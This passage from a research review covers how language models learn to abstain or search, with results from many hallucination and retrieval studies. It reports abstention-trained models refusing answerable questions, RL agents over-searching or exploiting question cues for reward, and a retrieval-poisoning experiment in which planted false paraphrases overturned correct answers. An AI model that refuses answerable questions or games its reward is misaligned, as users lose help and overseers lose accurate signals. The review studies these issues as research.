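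where p is its chance of being right if the question is answerable. When the question is clearly answerable, u is zero and a confidence of just over 25% is enough. At u = 20%, the model needs 50%. Above about 43%, it should abstain even if it is sure of the answer. Since half of these training questions had an "[IDK]" label, the model could gain a lot by learning to recognise the type of question.

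Training produced five specialised versions of the model, which were merged into one and then given another round of supervised training. The table shows the results on AA-Omniscience.

| Stage | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.5% | 85% |
| Version trained to follow instructions and abstain | 23.8% | 79% |
| Merged model | 24.5% | 65% |
| After final supervised training | 23.0% | 25% |

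In the last step, wrong answers fell from about 49% to 19% of all questions, while correct answers fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Two other K2-Horizon models, with 32 and 36 billion parameters, had no reinforcement learning and still reached hallucination rates of about 30%. Most of the caution therefore seems to come from supervised training. The abstention examples are a likely reason, but that stage also trained many other skills.

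The sampled responses in the abstention data were generated with AA-Omniscience's own prompt, which includes advice to admit ignorance. A model trained on these examples may learn to treat that wording as a signal to be cautious, and might guess more when a user asks the same question in a normal conversation. Some of the reinforcement learning questions also covered health, law and software, which are among the benchmark's subjects. The low hallucination rate was therefore measured with a prompt and on some subjects that were already used in training. Asking the same questions with different instructions would show how much of the caution depends on the prompt.

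### Reading knowledge or spotting obscure questions

Training reinforces any cue that helps predict a wrong answer. Models usually lack facts about obscure people, so declining whenever a name looks obscure can earn nearly as much reward as detecting whether the particular fact is stored. In one of Damani and colleagues' examples, the RLCR model was asked to name the winner of a 2018 oceanography award. It gave a wrong name with 25% confidence, and its stated reasons for doubt included that this person was not well known in the field. The low confidence was appropriate, but the same reasoning would also cast doubt on a correct answer about an obscure scientist.

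Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, list several ways to predict a model's errors from the question alone. The subject helps if the model is strong in science and weak in history. The format helps too, because a guess between two options is right half the time. Some test sets also list only one of several correct answers, such as "physics" for Daniel Bernoulli's field, though he worked in others too, and a predictor can learn which kinds of questions have this flaw. Seo and colleagues estimate how well such cues work alone and subtract this from a predictor's total performance. They conclude that existing methods rely heavily on these cues and generalise poorly as a result.

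They also criticise tests with fixed labels for unanswerable questions. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" has the same label for a tiny model as for a huge one, so a model needs only reading comprehension, not self-knowledge, to recognise the question as unanswerable. The same applies to K2-Horizon's "[IDK]" labels, although noticing that a question is too vague to answer can still be useful.

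A better test is to give the same questions to models with different knowledge. Researchers could use the same method to train two models to abstain, then look only at the questions that just one of them could answer before this training. If the models detect what they have stored, each should abstain mainly on the questions that only the other could answer. If they abstain because a question is obscure, both should abstain on the same questions. When Kadavath and colleagues compared two models in a similar way, the difference favored the first explanation but was small.

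After TruthRL training, Llama abstained on 45% of CRAG questions and Qwen, which knew fewer of the answers, abstained on 66%. Each model may be recognising its own gaps, or the two may have learned different cut-offs for how obscure a question can be before they abstain. The published totals are consistent with both explanations, but a question-by-question comparison would distinguish them.

Another control is to have a second model predict when the first one will succeed. *Looking Inward* (2024) counts a model's report about itself as introspection only if a stronger model, given the first one's training data and the same query, can't make the same report. It found evidence of introspection when models predicted their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) used a stricter comparison, with a second model whose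 knowledge was nearly identical, and found no such evidence for grammar in 21 open models. Neither study tested facts about people or places. For abstention, the second model could learn from a record of the first one's right and wrong answers, then predict which new questions the first one would answer correctly. If it predicted errors as well as the first model's abstentions did, those abstentions would not be evidence that the first model had access to its own knowledge.

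Researchers could also change which facts a model has stored and keep the questions the same. After training a model to abstain, they could teach it facts about half of a group of equally obscure people, using ordinary text without questions. A model that detects stored facts should begin to answer questions about that half and still decline questions about the other half. Researchers would have to check separately that the model can recall the new facts and has not merely encoded them. They should also ask for details that the new text left out. If the model begins to guess those as well, it is only detecting familiar names.

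## Deciding when to look a fact up

A model that lacks a fact can search for it instead of abstaining. But a search takes time and money, and the documents it returns can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a right answer is worth one point and a wrong one nothing. If m is the chance of being right from memory, d the chance after reading documents and c the cost of a search in points, searching pays when

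d − m > c

The decision is a test of self-knowledge because m is the model's chance of already knowing the answer. The value of d depends on m too. If documents correct a wrong answer with probability r and spoil a right one with probability h, then

d = m · (1 − h) + (1 − m) · r

and searching pays when

m < (r − c) / (r + h)

*Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on about 2,000 TriviaQA questions, first from memory and then with five passages of text. The model answered 54.1% correctly from memory. Accuracy rose to 84.1% when the passages came from a small pool that accompanied each question and usually contained the answer. When software had to find the passages among 3.5 million from Wikipedia, accuracy was only 55.5%, because they corrected 14.7% of all answers but made 13.2% wrong that had been right.

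The table applies these results to a model that is 40% or 90% sure where Pietro Mennea was born, assuming that r and h are the same at every level of confidence.

| | Pool | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected (r) | 73% | 32% |
| Right answers spoiled (h) | 7% | 24% |
| Chance of being right after a search, if 40% sure before | 81% | 49% |
| Chance of being right after a search, if 90% sure before | 91% | 71% |
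| A free search pays below | 91% | 57% |
| A search that costs 0.05 points pays below | 85% | 48% |

With the Wikipedia passages, searching raises a model's accuracy by 9 percentage points when it is 40% sure of its answer, but lowers it by 19 points when it is 90% sure. The actual loss may be smaller, since passages may change confident answers less often than uncertain ones.

If a wrong answer also loses a point, a guess with a 40% chance of being right scores −0.2 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Searching and then answering scores 0.63 with the pool but −0.01 with Wikipedia, before any penalty for searching. With poor documents, searching is no better than abstaining unless the model can still abstain after reading them.

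A search can lower accuracy more for a model that has memorized more facts. Qwen3-32B correctly answered 68.2% of the same questions from memory, but only 61.6% when given five Wikipedia passages.

### Popularity and confidence thresholds

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues proposed searching when an entity's popularity is low. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists this rule as a simple trigger, alongside later methods that use signals from the model itself. SeaKR reads the model's internal states, and Self-RAG trains the model to write a special token when it needs documents.

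A popularity threshold is easy to apply because it requires no access to the model, but it makes the same decision for every fact about an entity. A. A. Milne is famous, so the rule would skip the search even for a model that gets his birth year wrong. The rule also works poorly among obscure entities, because their page views are a weak guide to how often they appeared in the training data.

The confidence threshold for looking a fact up can differ between models and questions. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) compared simple uncertainty estimates with more elaborate systems for deciding when to retrieve. The simple estimates led to better answers on questions that need one fact and similar answers on questions that combine several. They also needed fewer than one retrieval per question on average, and often used several times less compute.

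Dong and colleagues used a stricter comparison. Their adaptive method retrieved passages when the model gave its own answer a low probability. They compared it with the best policy that ignores the question, such as retrieving one passage for a random half of the questions. Both had the same limit on the average number of passages per question. When that limit was half a passage, the adaptive method was better in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points.

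With a limit of one passage or more, this advantage almost disappeared for the pools, where documents rarely did harm. It remained substantial in two of the four Wikipedia settings, and was largest for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, at about 5 points. A perfect gate, which retrieved five passages only when they would correct a wrong answer, would have gained about 14 points, so confidence captured roughly a third of the possible benefit.

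It was almost useless for deciding whether to read five passages instead of one. Obtaining it also takes time, because the model must first answer from memory, which took nearly as long as answering with one passage. The method saves time only if it skips the search for most questions.

### Whether models weigh the cost

In those experiments, software applied the threshold. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make sensible choices themselves. Seven open models could answer each of 2,291 multiple-choice questions alone or give up points to use the answer of an expert whose accuracy was stated. This is simpler than using a search engine because the model doesn't have to read or judge documents.

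A right answer earned one point whether it came from the model or the expert. In the condition with the largest penalty for asking, a model lost at least 1.5 points each time it asked, so it scored lower with a correct expert answer than with its own wrong answer. The models still asked on 21% to 94% of trials, depending on the model.

The models asked an expert for help more often when their confidence was low, but they largely ignored how accurate the expert was. When asking was free, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points, given the models' confidence. The actual changes ranged from −4 to +6 points.

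The models choose poorly partly because they have trouble combining accuracies and costs. In a separate task that stated both, they chose the better action only 59–69% of the time. When the prompt gave the expected score of each action, they chose correctly 83–99.7% of the time.

You et al. also let software choose between a model's answer to a TriviaQA question and one from Qwen3-32B. This earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. But the software did just as well when it used each model's average accuracy instead of its stated confidence on each question. The gain came from correctly weighing the benefits and drawbacks of each option, and the models' stated confidence on individual questions added nothing measurable.

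### Learning to search

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to teach a model when to search. The model writes a search query, reads the results, and then searches again or answers. Search-R1, a widely copied method, rewards only correct final answers. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained without a penalty for searches was searching on almost every question by training step 50. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it had already found enough evidence.

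With a fixed penalty for every search, the model instead stopped making searches it needed, and its accuracy collapsed around step 250. Agents that answer questions about images can also search too much or too little. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) reports search rates of nearly 100% when training lacked either a search penalty or a balanced mix of questions. In *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), a penalty alone discouraged searches on hard questions, while a reward for every search made the agent search almost always.

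A fixed rule is also a poor fit because the model changes during training. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Their method, SAAS, therefore keeps measuring what the model knows. For each question, the model makes one group of attempts with search and one without:

- If enough attempts without search succeed, every search on that question costs points.
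- If only attempts with search succeed, searches cost points only beyond the smallest number that led to a right answer.
- In all other cases, searches are free.

The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, so the model can't gain by guessing quickly. It also starts only after accuracy has stopped improving, when the model has learned to use the search tool. *AutoSearch* (2026) similarly gives the highest reward for stopping at the first point where the model can answer correctly.

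The table compares training methods for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. StepSearch trains the model to plan its searches, and HiPRAG rewards it for searches that return informative passages.

| Method | TriviaQA accuracy | Searches per question | PopQA accuracy | Searches per question | Average accuracy, seven tests | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 55.7% | 0 | 16.9% | 0 | 29.1% | 0 |
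| Search-R1 | 68.3% | 1.11 | 44.9% | 1.26 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| StepSearch | 67.8% | 1.28 | 43.6% | 1.17 | 47.6% | 1.69 |
| HiPRAG | 74.0% | 2.04 | 46.8% | 2.03 | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| SAAS | 74.0% | 0.56 | 47.4% | 1.01 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

HiPRAG has the highest average accuracy, but it makes about 110 more searches than SAAS for each additional question it answers correctly.

SAAS searched about half as often on TriviaQA, where the model already knew many answers, as on PopQA, where it knew few. This is consistent with the model searching mainly when it lacked the fact. But the model could instead have learned to recognise the two kinds of question and search more on one kind, and averages can't rule that out.

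Training for correct answers alone can also make a model abstain less often when the evidence is missing. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) removed the evidence for some questions from the document collection, so the correct response after searching was to abstain. Before training with the Search-R1 method, a Qwen2.5 model abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 training steps, this fell to between 3% and 14%.

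A penalty for wrong answers should prevent this, but a standard step in the training algorithm can make the size of the penalty irrelevant. The algorithm divides the rewards for a group of attempts by the spread of those rewards. Yang and colleagues prove that if a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, a penalty of 0.1 points has the same effect as a penalty of ten, so they leave out the division. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead changes the reward for abstaining during training, depending on whether the agent is abstaining too much or too little.

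### Over-searching

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) studied searches that can't improve a model's response, either because the model already knows the answer or because the question has none. They assembled 1,188 questions. Half were unanswerable because they asked about the future or other unknowns ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), made a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or left out necessary information. The answerable half were similar in wording and length.

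Nine models answered questions with and without a Wikipedia search tool, which they could use up to ten times per question. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, and every model improved. With search, the average rate of abstaining on unanswerable questions fell from about 55% to 48%.

Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 61% to 28%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi-K2, abstained slightly more often with search. For most models, then, search raised accuracy a lot and lowered abstention slightly.

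The balance between accuracy and abstention gets worse as a model searches more. Xie and colleagues raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. The first search brought most of the gain in accuracy. Accuracy peaked at around seven searches, but abstention kept declining after that.

One reason may be that people seldom write about what nobody knows. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Six models abstained on 89–99% of questions when all the documents indicated this, and on 16–20% when all the documents seemed to support an answer. Some of this difference may arise because questions with documents that openly say there is no answer are themselves easier to recognise as unanswerable. Adding ten artificial documents of this kind per question raised abstention by only 3.6 percentage points.

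Instructions helped more. Telling the models they could abstain, showing them examples, or having them first judge whether the question was answerable raised average abstention from 50% to 60–63%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points.

Seo and colleagues' criticism of fixed labels applies here too, since most of these questions are unanswerable for every model.

### Minecraft items newer than the documents

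*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) includes questions whose answers exist but should be in neither the model nor its documents. The documents are pages from the wiki of the video game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025. Models could search these pages and use their own memory, so they should abstain only if neither provides the answer. Of the 1,000 questions, 700 have answers in the pages. The other 300 are about later additions, such as how many armour points copper horse armour provides.

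To pass, an answer must state that the model lacks the information. An answer that copper horse armour doesn't exist fails, because a model with old documents can't rule it out. The table gives averages over 27 models in 40 configurations, some with reasoning on and some with it off.

| | Correct abstentions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search, five passages | 56.4% | 68.5% |
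| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

In the Minecraft test, one search made models abstain far more often, whereas in Xie and colleagues' test, search made them abstain less. The difference may come from the kinds of unanswerable questions used. A passage that lists leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour shows fairly clearly that copper is missing, while a page about past World Cups doesn't show that nobody knows the next winner. The models also abstained so rarely when answering the Minecraft questions from memory that there was much more room for improvement.

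The two studies agree about the effect of further searches. In Thakur and colleagues' test, searching more than once reduced correct abstention by ten points and raised accuracy by less than one point. When asked for the "archetypes" of a new creature called the Sulfur Cube, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B invented three from memory. It correctly abstained after one search, but after more searches it found a page about the Magma Cube, an older creature, and described that instead. The extra text may matter as much as the extra searching, because retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also reduced abstention.

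Thakur and colleagues also tested three models that other researchers had trained to abstain. "Attempted" is the share of answerable questions that a model tried to answer.

| Model | Correct abstentions | Attempted | Accuracy | Accuracy before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% | 57.9% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% | 49.1% |

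All three abstained much more often than before, but also on many questions they could have answered. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the training shifted the models toward abstaining without improving the trade-off between abstaining and answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such training, matched Abstain-R1's 87.7% while attempting 78.7% of the answerable questions.

That trade-off is the best result among 40 other configurations, many of them much larger models, so it is a demanding standard for a model with 3 billion parameters. Abstain-R1 did improve on its base model, which abstained correctly on 75.7% of questions and attempted 75.9% with the same prompt template. Training raised correct abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts by about 3 points.

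The test conditions also differed from those in training. Abstain-R1 was trained without retrieved documents, and the Trust-Align models were trained to abstain whenever the documents lacked the answer, even if the models could have answered from memory.

### Search with citations

Short factual questions are now fairly easy for a model with a search engine. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that GPT-5 with web search reaches 95% on SimpleQA. Their own test uses longer conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and models must cite a source for each claim. A language model then looks up the sources. A claim counts as hallucinated if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, and in programming a whole response fails if it contains an invented package or function. HalluHard's hallucination rates are shares of claims or, for programming,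 of responses, unlike the rates in earlier sections. The models tested date from late 2025.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

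Search cut the average by 16 points for GPT-5.2 and by half for Claude Opus 4.5, though it didn't help GPT-5.2 in law or Opus in programming. It prevented invented sources much better than invented contents. On research questions, Opus's share of claims with a bad reference fell from 39% to 7%, but 29.5% of its claims still went beyond what the source supported, as did 52% of GPT-5.2's. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. They found the right paper but attributed details to it that they hadn't read.

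### Gaps that search leaves open

The entities that models know least about also tend to have the fewest documents written about them. Even within Wikipedia, Kandpal and colleagues' search worked slightly less well for rare facts. Many people and places have no Wikipedia article, and if only one page elsewhere covers them, it may not rank near the top of the search results.

A question can also be ambiguous because two things share a name. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has one answer for the country and another for the American state. Xie and colleagues included it among their questions with missing information. Models abstained or asked for clarification on only 28% of these questions without search and 22% with it. A search for an obscure person may return mostly pages about a better-known namesake.

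Documents can also repeat an error. Yang and colleagues added eight paraphrases of one false claim to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and left the true source in place. Across the models they tested, this overturned 58–73% of previously correct answers. Three agents they examined more closely adopted the false answer in 25–34% of cases when they found the true source, compared with 70–85% when they didn't. The paraphrases misled the agents mainly by filling the top results, after which the agents stopped searching. Training agents to keep looking for the original source reduced the share of overturned answers to about 30%.

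Search helps only if the model uses it, and a model that decides for itself when to search must first detect that it lacks a fact. Fan and colleagues asked models, without search, about artworks and papers, some invented and some real but obscure. The models often declined to answer about the invented ones but tended to give wrong answers about the real ones. The researchers suggest that the training data contains just enough about obscure items to prompt a guess.

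A confidence threshold doesn't trigger a search when the model is sure of such a guess. With the 57% threshold from the Wikipedia example, Gemma would have named BMW as the maker of the Volvo bus without searching, because it gave that answer a probability of 76%.
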